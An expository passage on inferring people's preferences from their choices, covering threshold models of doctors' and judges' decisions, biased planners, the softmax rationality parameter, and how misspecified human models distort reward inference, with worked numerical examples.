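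Laidlaw and Russell need a smoothness condition to ensure that the explanations still agree after the thresholds move. The condition concerns the share of patients about whom the doctor's rule disagrees with the closest matching rule based on other data. If her c changed to c′, this share could grow by a factor of at most 1 + α|c′ − c|, where α is a constant.

They give an example in which, without this condition, doctors with different preferences make the same decisions. Two tests give scores from −1 to 1, and a patient's two scores are always both positive or both negative. One doctor uses only the first test and has a c of 0.4. Another uses only the second and has a c of 0.6. Given the probabilities in the example, both doctors treat exactly the patients with positive scores, so an observer couldn't tell them apart however many decisions they made. Yet the first doctor thinks missing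 a heart attack is 1.5 times as bad as treating needlessly, while the second thinks treating needlessly is 1.5 times as bad as missing a heart attack.

The patients at the margin differ between the two doctors. Among patients whose first score is close to zero, 40% are having heart attacks, compared with 60% of those whose second score is close to zero. If the doctor who uses the first test raised her c slightly, she would send home some patients with a low first score and a high second score, and no threshold on the second test would reproduce that. The disagreement would then rise from zero to a positive number, which smoothness rules out because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

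When smoothness holds, the observer can recover c but may need on the order of 1/ε² decisions instead of 1/ε. A wrong explanation can have a c that is off by ε if the heart attack rate among its patients at the margin is off by ε. Replacing a share ε of those patients with others is enough to change the rate by that much. The patients within ε of the threshold are about p_c × ε of the total, so the wrong explanation may fit all but a share p_c × ε² of the doctor's decisions. The observer needs roughly 1/(p_c ε²) decisions to see one that doesn't fit.

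In one of Laidlaw and Russell's constructed cases, one doctor ignores a test and another gives it a small weight in the wrong direction. With ε = 0.01 and p_c = 0.1, the doctors' values of c are 0.50 and 0.54, but they disagree about only one patient in 5,000. An observer would need about 15,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing such a patient. An observer who knew how the doctor used the data could estimate c to within 0.01 from 3,689 decisions at the same p_c.

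A long medical record makes the problem only slightly harder if the doctor relies on a few of its items. The number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the number of items she uses, but only with the logarithm of the number available. This result still requires smoothness, which may fail if ignoring different items leads to almost the same decisions.

### Wrong beliefs and random slips

All these results require both the observer and the doctor to know the true probability of a heart attack given the data the doctor uses. She can ignore the ECG, as long as she knows how often patients with a given blood pressure and heart rate are having heart attacks.

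Suppose instead that her c is 0.1 but she thinks each patient's probability of a heart attack is half its true value. She will treat only patients whose true probability is at least 20%, and the observer will conclude that her c is 0.2. As with the tennis players, a false belief can look like a preference. If she instead gives small probabilities too much weight, as people often do when they choose between gambles, the observer will infer a c that is too low. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected cost, and leave such cases to later work.

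The estimator also can't account for random slips, because it requires a single threshold that fits every decision. If the doctor treats a patient who has a 15% probability of being ill and later sends home one with a 60% probability because she misread a chart, no threshold fits both decisions. A doctor who slips on 2% of decisions has only a 22% chance of making 74 decisions without a slip.

Laidlaw and Russell argue that random error is unrealistic in clear cases, since a doctor wouldn't randomly leave obvious heart attacks untreated. But the observer infers c from the borderline cases, which they accept are probably the hardest for people to decide. The observer therefore needs the doctor to be consistent in the cases where she is most likely to waver.

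Softmax would allow for some wavering. The expected cost of sending a patient home minus that of treating him is (1 − c)q − c(1 − q), which is just q − c, so

log odds of treating = β(q − c).

If she treats 27% of patients with a 10% probability of a heart attack and 73% of those with a 30% probability, then β is 10 and c is 0.2. But the same formula predicts she would treat 12% of patients with no chance of a heart attack, which supports Laidlaw and Russell's objection. An observer could combine the two approaches by using softmax with the probabilities that leave out the ECG, but would still have to assume the right shape for the noise.

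### Radiologists and judges

In practice, the observer seldom knows the probabilities, and decision-makers often differ in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. They counted a case as missed if a patient went home without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days.

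Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in c, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer. Because radiologists received X-rays almost at random, this is good evidence that some are worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

Chan and colleagues therefore estimated each radiologist's skill and preferences together. On average, radiologists behaved as though missing a case was 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which corresponds to a c of 0.13. Most had similar preferences, with a ratio of 5.60 (a c of 0.15) at the 10th percentile and 7.91 (a c of 0.11) at the 90th. Less skilled radiologists had good reason to diagnose more people, since they could not otherwise avoid missing cases. An observer who ignored skill would have mistaken this caution for a stronger dislike of missed cases.

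Chan and colleagues still assume that each radiologist chooses the best threshold for their skill. A radiologist who overestimated their skill would set the threshold too high, and the model's estimate of how much they dislike unnecessary diagnoses would be too high.

Testing for heart attacks seems to involve mistakes of this kind. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023) say that up to 90% of these tests in emergency departments are wasted, yet missed heart attacks are still the leading malpractice claim. They propose testing fewer patients at predictably low risk and more of the high-risk patients who currently go untested. A change in c could justify testing more or fewer patients overall, but not testing low-risk patients while high-risk patients go untested.

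We can use the same reasoning to detect mistakes without knowing c. In New York City, judges decided whether to release defendants before trial based on their risk of failing to appear in court. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom fail to appear, and detains another group, at most 30% of whom would have failed to appear. No single c can justify both decisions, even if the judge knew things about the defendants that aren't in the data.

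Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases. They couldn't observe whether detained defendants would have appeared in court, so they bounded the risk of nonappearance using similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. At least 20% of the judges made decisions that no value of c could justify, because they reacted too little to differences in risk.

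Rambachan and Ludwig let c vary with a defendant's race and with either age or the seriousness of the charge, but not with every recorded detail. If c could vary with every detail, any set of decisions would be consistent with accurate predictions. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the 20% depends on which details the researchers let c vary with. Laidlaw and Russell likewise suggest estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance, to see whether a doctor holds the two groups to different standards.

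The result also depends on which outcomes we assume the judges were trying to prevent. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as failures to appear, the share of judges whose decisions fit no value of c rose to at least 64%. An observer who assumes the wrong outcome may therefore conclude that a judge predicts poorly when the judge is trying to prevent something else.

The largest inconsistencies all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in between, every judge's decisions were consistent with some value of c. Borderline cases are best for estimating c, but an observer who looked only at those could miss the evidence that a judge was misjudging risk. The middle group is also a weaker test, because its members differ less in risk.

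An observer can also ask what values would justify people's decisions without claiming that those people hold them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does this for bail. It finds that judges' decisions are preferable to those of a risk score alone if a false positive is about as bad as a false negative, or worse.

Few judges seem consistent enough for an estimator that requires a perfect threshold. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way only 76% of the time. The researchers also looked for simple rules that predicted each magistrate's decisions well. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any of these rules.

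Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of those exceptions, and every one involved an error in the data, charges in another county, or details of the case that the dataset left out. An observer with only the dataset could not have distinguished a magistrate's carelessness from a good reason to make an exception.

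## Modelling a known bias or fitting the noise level

Because the observer knew that the doctor was ignoring the ECG, it could work out her values. An observer who doesn't know someone's bias could keep the softmax model and fit β, treating a person who makes more mistakes as noisier. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much an observer gains from knowing the bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied how well a fitted β can substitute for that knowledge. Both groups simulated biased people, so they could check the reward the observer inferred against the true one.

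### Biases as changes to one equation

Both studies start from the Bellman equation, which value iteration solves:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

This is the same calculation as for the simulated grid walkers earlier. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. Changing one part of the equation produces one kind of biased planner.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
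|---|---|
| Myopia | γ is too low, or the calculation stops after h steps |
| Optimism | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′) × exp(ω × [r + γV(s′)]) |
| Extremal | r + γV(s′) becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) |

Suppose a walker can reach a reward of 1 in one step or a reward of 4 in six. With γ = 0.9, the distant reward is worth 2.13 and the near one 0.9, so she walks to the distant one. With γ = 0.5, the distant reward is worth 0.06 and the near one 0.5, so she takes the near one.

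An optimist overestimates the chance of whatever she wants to happen. If a shortcut works half the time and is worth 2 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, an optimist with ω = 1 puts its chance of working at 88%. If success were worth 1, she would put that chance at 73%. Her beliefs therefore depend on her reward, unlike those of someone who is misinformed about the shortcut.

People with the extremal bias judge an experience by its most intense moment. At α = 1, the value of a route is the highest single reward along it, so such a person would prefer a walk with one sight worth 5 to one with three sights worth 3 each, although the second has the higher total.

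### When a mistake reveals more than a good choice

Chan and colleagues found that some biased people reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational person does, if the observer knows the bias.

In one example, a walker crosses a 5×5 grid of ice with holes in it. One reward is worth 4, and a smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational walker always goes round a hole to reach the larger reward, so her route doesn't show whether the smaller one is worth anything. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0. An observer who knows how far ahead she plans can therefore learn the smaller reward's value from her route.

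This extra knowledge would help an observer if the larger reward disappeared, because the observer would then need to know whether the smaller one was worth the trip. To act well on the same grid, the observer would only need to copy the rational walker.

Chan and colleagues measure how much behaviour can reveal by its mutual information with the reward:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour).

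H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing how the person would act in every state. With four equally likely rewards, the observer starts with an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If the person behaves identically under all four, the observer learns nothing and the mutual information is 0. If she behaves differently under each, the observer can identify the reward and the mutual information is 1.39.

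They prove that a rational person's behaviour can have zero mutual information with the reward while some irrational person's behaviour has the maximum. The irrational person in this proof is artificial, because her actions are used as a code for her reward. Their second proof compares a rational person with a softmax chooser when one option is worth some positive whole number and the other is worth 0. The rational person always picks the first option, whatever its value. The softmax chooser picks it with a probability that rises with its value, so that probability identifies the value.

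This second result assumes that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities. At β = 1, a softmax chooser picks an option worth 3 over one worth 0 about 95% of the time, and an option worth 4 over one worth 0 about 98% of the time. An observer who sees only her choices therefore needs many of them to tell whether an option is worth 3 or 4.

### Drivers who plan a few steps ahead

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. She had one of four preferences about how closely to keep to her target speed, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever her preference. When she planned only three or five, she drove off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed.

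The observer's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. An observer that learns nothing keeps assigning a probability of 25% to each preference and has a loss of 1.39. The third column shows the average loss converted back into a probability.

| Steps planned ahead | Average log loss | Equivalent probability of the true preference | Similarity of estimated and true reward |
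|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

The losses are close to what we would expect if the short-sighted driver's behaviour only split the four preferences into two groups. If two preferences lead to overtaking and two to merging, the average remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693. If one leads to overtaking and three to merging, it is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. So her behaviour shows roughly which group her preference belongs to, but doesn't distinguish between preferences within a group.

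The last column comes from a different method, which searches for the single reward that best explains the driving. A value of 1 means that the estimated weights have the same proportions as the true ones. Chan and colleagues started the search at the true reward to keep it from settling on a poor solution. A real observer wouldn't know the true reward, so 0.999 is probably too optimistic.

The same pattern appeared in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. After seeing 30 actions, the observer had learned more from at least one setting of each bias tested than from rational behaviour. The only exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. The observer learned most from optimism with ω = 3.16, and second most from a person who treats all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, so that a 90% chance feels like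 55%.

However, this comparison uses the best setting for each bias, and many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. It shows that biased behaviour can be more informative, but not that people's actual biases usually make their behaviour more informative.

### The cost of assuming softmax

In all of those results, the observer knew the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume softmax with β = 10 instead. This worsened its inferences by far more than they had varied between correctly modelled biases, and sometimes made them worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

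That is possible because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the random environments, an observer that spreads its belief evenly over 64 rewards has a loss of 4.16. An observer that becomes nearly certain of a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.91.

In the ice grid, for example, a walker who looks only four steps ahead may take a small reward because she doesn't see the larger one. A softmax observer assumes she compared the two and concludes that the reward she took can't be much worse than the other.

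An observer with an imperfect model can still avoid this. In many cases it did much better than the softmax observer when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it modelled the wrong kind of myopia, treating a walker with a fixed planning limit as one who discounts the future too steeply, or the reverse.

The strength of a person's bias may change from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues' model, which let planning depth vary, predicted the actions of pedestrians and drivers better than a model with unlimited foresight. Using a single depth kept about 60% of that advantage for pedestrians but less than 30% for drivers. Near other vehicles, the varying-depth model gave more weight to shallow planning for pedestrians and to deeper planning for drivers.

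Chan and colleagues' comparison does not show how much of the damage came from softmax and how much from setting β to 10. An observer who expected more mistakes might have drawn weaker conclusions from the same behaviour.

### Why overestimating β is worse

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the office worker's true β is 1 and tea is better for her by 1, so she chooses it 73% of the time. The observer starts by giving equal probability to three possibilities: she prefers tea by 1, she is indifferent, or she prefers coffee by 1. It then sees her choose tea seven times and coffee three times.

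If she prefers tea, the probability of this record is p⁷ × (1 − p)³, where p is the softmax probability of choosing tea. If she prefers coffee, the two powers swap. If she is indifferent, it is 1/1,024 whatever β is. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| β the observer assumes | Prefers tea | Indifferent | Prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 1 (correct) | 68% | 31% | 1% |
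| 10 | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% |

An observer that sets β ten times too low learns less than it could, but still considers tea the most likely preference. If it sets β ten times too high, it assumes that a tea lover would almost never buy coffee. The three coffees then make it practically certain that she has no preference, when in fact she prefers tea, and it would see no reason to go to any trouble to bring her tea.

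Underestimating β does limited harm here because an observer who assumes a β of 0 keeps its initial beliefs, but the harm from overestimating β has no such limit. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a person's suboptimal choice has a probability of at most exp(−β × m) under her true reward, where m is how much worse the choice was than the best option. Each coffee has an m of 1, so at β = 10 each coffee she chooses counts against her true reward by a factor of at least 22,000.

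They also state that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula, and the claim is not true in general, because if someone always buys tea, the best-fitting preference for tea is infinitely strong. An observer who assumed too low a β would still conclude that she prefers tea to coffee, but could misjudge by how much.

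Their simulations show a similar difference. When the observer underestimated β, a planner using the inferred reward did about as well as one using the correct β, but the inferred reward values were further from the true ones. Those values would matter to an observer deciding, for instance, how much more to pay for tea.

A more recent test supports the asymmetry. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated people with four levels of β, from random to nearly optimal, and had the observer assume each level in turn. Slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the observer did best when it assumed a β below the true one, probably because this kept it from reading too much into so few actions.

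### Fitting β to a known reward

To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues assigned each simulated person a reward, then found the β that made the person's choices most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes such calibration as necessary for identifying β. But all the candidate rewards in these simulations had the same overall size, so the observer might have been able to estimate β without calibration by averaging over the possible rewards. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it.

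They simulated people on 10×10 grids with tiles of four colours. The reward for landing on each colour was unknown, and the observer considered about 1,000 possible combinations. It learned from three types of feedback:

- In a demonstration, the person walks across the grid.
- In a comparison, she chooses the better of two finished walks.
- In an emergency stop, she watches a robot's planned walk and picks the moment at which it should end.

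The softmax formula covers all three kinds of feedback, each with a different set of options. A demonstrator chooses among the possible moves at each step, someone making a comparison chooses between two walks, and someone stopping the robot chooses among all possible stopping times.

For each type, the observer fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. When softmax noise was the only error in people's choices, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average. When people were very noisy, the observer recovered rewards much better with the fitted β than when it assumed β = 1, and about as well as when it was given the true β.

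### Which biases a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who had the myopic, extremal or optimistic bias and chose by softmax over their distorted values. They measured regret, which is 0 if a planner using the inferred reward does as well as one using the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations for the myopic and extremal biases, but not for optimism. When one person had both the myopic and extremal biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 when the observer knew both biases exactly. The uncertainty on each figure is around 0.1, so the last two may not differ. But with a single bias, the fitted β often did considerably worse than the exact model.

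In another test, they changed the fixed β that the observer assumed for myopic people. Raising it from 1 to 5 made inference worse, and lowering it to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted version. This suggests that some of the damage Chan and colleagues saw came from their choice of β = 10.

To find out why fitting β compensated less well for optimism than for myopia, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β separately for each possible reward. For myopic people it hardly changed, so a β fitted to one reward also suited others. For optimists it varied much more, which makes sense because their beliefs shift with what they want. Extreme optimists also behaved in ways that softmax couldn't reproduce closely with any reward.

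A good fit doesn't guarantee accurate inference either. Softmax closely matched the behaviour of people with severe myopia (γ = 0.1), and the best β was nearly the same for every reward. Yet an observer using the fitted softmax did worse than one who knew the bias. Many different rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the observer couldn't tell which was right.

A bias may also affect one type of feedback and not another. An optimist might plan a walk badly because she expects not to slip, but her optimism wouldn't affect how she compares two finished walks. Myopia can affect comparisons too, if a person gives too little weight to the later part of each walk. Fitting β helped with myopic comparisons but made little difference to myopic emergency stops.

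### Choosing what to ask

If the observer can choose which type of feedback to request, its estimate of β also affects the questions it asks. Demonstrations can reveal a lot because the person selects from many possible walks, but Ghosal and colleagues found that they are the most informative type only when β is high. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even though β was the same for both types. When demonstrating at low β, the person often wanders into a walk that reveals little, whereas a comparison can restrict her to two walks whose difference matters.

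In one simulation, people were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable in comparisons (β = 10). An observer who assumed a β of 1 for both asked the wrong questions, and using the correct β to choose questions made a large difference. In another, the observer assumed a β of 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1. In that case, the right β mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions. Observers can also adjust β within a single type of feedback, as Horter and colleagues do for individual comparisons.

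The earlier test with seven people collected comparisons as well as demonstrations. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, five of each for every assigned reward. Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered with arrow keys at six steps per second, and their marker kept sliding in the same direction if they didn't press a key in time. They had unlimited time for the comparisons.

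Fitting β significantly improved results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34). Participants made few mistakes in the comparisons, so assuming β = 1 probably underestimated how reliably they chose, and underestimating this does little harm. The benefit of fitting β was clearest when the observer could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001).

The result for demonstrations comes from only seven people, so it is fairly weak evidence, particularly if the test treated all 35 combinations of person and reward as independent. The study's design also favours fitting β, because time pressure and a sliding marker mostly cause clumsy moves that have little to do with which colours are valuable. The participants were paid for their time, not their scores, so the calibration also assumes that they tried to earn points that were worth nothing to them.

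### Weaker choices and reversed ones

The clumsy moves in the user study weaken the link between reward and choice, which a lower β can represent. If a bias halves the log odds of every choice, halving β reproduces it exactly, and the observer only needs more data. But if a bias makes someone choose the worse option more often than the better one, only a negative β would predict this, and it would also reverse the predictions for choices the person gets right.

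Suppose a myopic walker chooses between two rewards whose values always differ by 1. She takes the better one 80% of the time when it is nearer and 40% of the time when it is farther away. Over equal numbers of both kinds of choice, she takes the better reward 60% of the time, so an observer who calibrates β on those choices gets ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The observer then watches her choose between two new rewards, the farther of which is better. She takes the nearer one 60% of the time. At β = 0.41, each choice of the nearer reward multiplies by 1.5 the observer's odds that it is better, and each choice of the farther one divides them by 1.5. After 20 choices, 12 for the nearer reward, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. After 100 choices, 60 for the nearer, they are more than 3,000 to 1. With a low β, the observer takes longer to become confident in the wrong answer,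 but still does so given enough data.

The calibration choices would have revealed this problem if the observer had separated them by distance instead of pooling them. When someone with a known reward usually picks the worse option in one kind of situation, the observer needs a model of why. A rough model may be enough, since Chan and colleagues' observer usually did better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed softmax. But the calibration must include the situations where the bias reverses her choices, and an observer with no idea what the bias might be could easily leave them out.

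## How far a model of human choice can be wrong

An observer can match the myopic walker's overall rate of good choices exactly and still become confident that she prefers the wrong reward. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans explain how good predictions and wrong preferences can go together. (Owain Evans also worked on the lunch model.)

In one example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the 100th. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model in which she is working toward the goal could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it gets only 98 right. Choosing the more accurate model then means choosing the wrong account of what she wants. The mistake would show if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model predicts that she would ignore it.

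Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect the right model to predict finer details better, such as which part of the task she does first, but they point to a precedent against this in language modelling. Linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a chain of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. Steinhardt and Evans suspect that the trees helped only with uncommon sentences, which hardly affect average accuracy.

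The other main example is procrastination. Someone has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last one. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A model that assumes optimal planning with softmax noise predicts that she would start at once if she wanted the paper done. After six idle days, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work. When she finally writes the paper, the model attributes all nine days of behavior to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate.

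Hyperbolic discounting explains why she delays even though she cares about the paper. Suppose k = 1 and finishing brings a reward of 2.5 the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. Each day before the deadline, she therefore prefers to work the next day. On the day of the deadline, she can no longer put it off, and working is worth 0.25 while not working is worth 0. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

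### Two standards for a harmless error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. Their observer has unlimited data and assumes that a rule f turns the person's reward into behaviour. The person really follows a different rule, g. If her true reward is R, the observer settles on some reward R′ that explains what she does:

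f(R′) = g(R).

A model of human choice f is robust to an error if every reward R′ that could be inferred from the person's behavior using f is equivalent to the person's true reward R, whatever R is. Skalse and Abate also require that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way f rules out.

Whether two rewards count as equivalent depends on what the observer will do with them. Under the weaker of the two standards, both rewards must have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a helper who can always carry out the best plan. Under the stricter standard, both must rank all policies in the same order, including bad and randomised ones. This matters to a helper who may have to settle for a worse plan.

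For instance, suppose tea is worth 3, coffee 2 and soup 0, but the observer infers 3, 1 and 0. Tea is best under both sets of values, so the inference meets the weaker standard. It fails the stricter one because the true values rank a guaranteed coffee above a coin toss between tea and soup (2 against 1.5), while the inferred values rank it below (1 against 1.5).

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes. These are multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Potential-based shaping is how a woman who likes the park and one who likes the walk there can behave identically.

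### What optimality and softmax tolerate

An observer who assumes that people always choose optimally has no margin for error. Skalse and Abate assume that an optimal person chooses each of the best actions at least sometimes, so two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they have the same best actions. Each pattern of behaviour therefore corresponds to a single group of rewards that share the same best actions. If the person's behaviour differs at all from what the model predicts for her true reward, the observer will match it to the wrong group.

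This observer cannot meet the stricter standard even when the person is optimal, because three drinks allow only seven possible sets of best drinks but infinitely many ways to order all the policies.

Softmax does better, because it meets the weaker standard as long as, in every situation, the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Softmax can reproduce any set of choice probabilities that are all above zero, and it always ranks the most frequent action as the best. The observer therefore identifies the best action whenever the person takes it most often, however strange the rest of her behaviour is.

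Suppose a person values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and soup at 0. She chooses by softmax with β = 1, except on 20% of days, when she presses a button at random. She buys tea 60% of the time, coffee 26% and soup 14%. An observer who assumes she follows softmax every day, and sets soup to 0, infers values of 1.46 for tea and 0.64 for coffee. The observer correctly infers that she likes tea best, but wrongly infers that she prefers a coin toss between tea and soup to a certain coffee, when she is indifferent between them.

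Lapses therefore fail the stricter standard, as does every error except a wrong β. A wrong β only rescales the inferred utilities, so comparisons between them stay the same. The error in β can even differ from one reward to another. Skalse and Abate prove that in the model where people get a bonus for being unpredictable, the observer can likewise be wrong only about the weight of the bonus.

A wrong β is harmless only if the inferred utilities can shrink or grow to compensate. In the earlier example, an observer assumed a β of 10 and decided that a tea drinker was indifferent. The utilities could not adjust there because the observer considered only preferences of exactly 1 or 0. A preference of 0.085 for tea would have fitted the tea drinker's choices perfectly.

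Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that other models should have the same kind of tolerance if they are continuous, meaning that small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. If such a model's predictions did not depend on the scale of rewards, it would predict the same behaviour whether tea was better by 1 or by a billionth and so, by continuity, the same behaviour as if the person were indifferent. This would hold for every reward, so the model would predict the same behaviour whatever she wanted. The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale, and an observer can often get the scale wrong without changing the order of any policies.

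The weaker standard is stricter than it sounds. The coffee lover who buys tea on 70% of days out of habit fails it, because her most frequent choice isn't her best one. The standard can also penalise harmless errors. If two routes are equally good and someone slightly favours the left one, the observer will conclude that only the left route is optimal. That counts as a failure, although a helper who always took her left would leave her no worse off.

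### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of these models is robust to any error in the discount factor γ, even under the weaker standard, unless people's actions do not affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why using the example of a person who can reach a destination directly or through a third place.

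Say that a woman walks home either directly or through a park. Entering the park is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. Her choices fit a reward of 1 for entering the park. To this observer, they fit equally well if entering is worth 181 and leaving is worth −200, because

181 − 0.90 × 200 = 1.

With her real discount factor, however, the second reward makes the park route worth 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1. A helper who planned with that reward and the correct discount factor would therefore keep her out of the park.

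Misjudging what the person thinks her actions do can mislead the observer just as much. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone moves around a grid. If the floor is slippery, a step to the right takes her straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose she gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. If she believes the floor is slippery, she expects a step right to be worth 1 on average, so she will step right just as often as someone who gets 1 for every move to the right. An observer who thinks she expects to go straight will infer that she likes going straight right, when she actually dislikes it.

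In 2023 Skalse and Abate asked only whether two rewards were exactly equivalent, which left open the possibility that a small error in γ causes only a small error in the inferred reward. To check this, they later defined a distance between rewards. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that can be produced from it by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, scales the results to the same length, and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

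The worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if the distance between the inferred and true rewards is small, up to constant factors. Even a slight error in the assumed discount factor rules out any guarantee that this distance is below 0.5, so for some rewards the inferred reward could be about as far off as an unrelated one. The same is true of errors in the assumed outcomes of actions.

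They also consider an observer whose model is slightly wrong about how often people make each choice. With β = 1, a person buys tea 50.25% of the time if tea is better by 0.01, and 49.75% if coffee is better by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse these two preferences, and the distance between them is 1. No continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true preferences under such errors, however small.

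This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on people who barely prefer one option to the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but show that excluding rewards with small numbers doesn't help. If tea is worth 100.01 and coffee 100, the numbers are large but the choices are the same as before. A minimum on the differences that affect her choices would help. If she prefers one drink by at least 1, she chooses it at least 73% of the time, so an observer who knows this minimum can tell which drink she prefers despite an error of half a percentage point.

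### When a small error does limited damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure how wrong a model is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour,

Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the real probability of each action and q(a) is the probability the observer assumes. If someone buys tea 70% of the time, a model that predicts 65% has a divergence of 0.006, and one that predicts 95% has a divergence of 0.32.

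They begin with an example in which the inference can go wrong. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ), so she wants a high number if θ is near 1 and a low one if θ is near 0. The observer sees her choose the number 1 and infers from a softmax model that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than softmax predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1.

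If that interval covers a trillionth of the range, fewer than one in a thousand of their choices fall inside it, and the divergence is only about 0.01. Yet the number the observer saw is the one they are most likely to pick, so the true θ could be near 0. Hong and colleagues prove that if actions are continuous, one can construct a person like this for any set of observed choices and make the divergence as small as one likes.

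The construction depends on designing the person after seeing the data. More than 99.9% of this person's choices would fall outside the interval, so a larger random sample would correct the mistake. Hong and colleagues consider their construction unlikely to matter in practice.

Their good news requires two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of each action, plotted against the unknown reward, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

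expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person actually gets into. Because the bound applies to the squared error, a model with a hundredth of the divergence only reduces the bound on the error itself to a tenth.

Roughly, log-concavity means that if an action becomes less appealing as a reward grows, it can't become more appealing again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid where this plausible condition fails. In their grid, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when to expect the condition to hold, and that in most real cases many rewards fit equally well.

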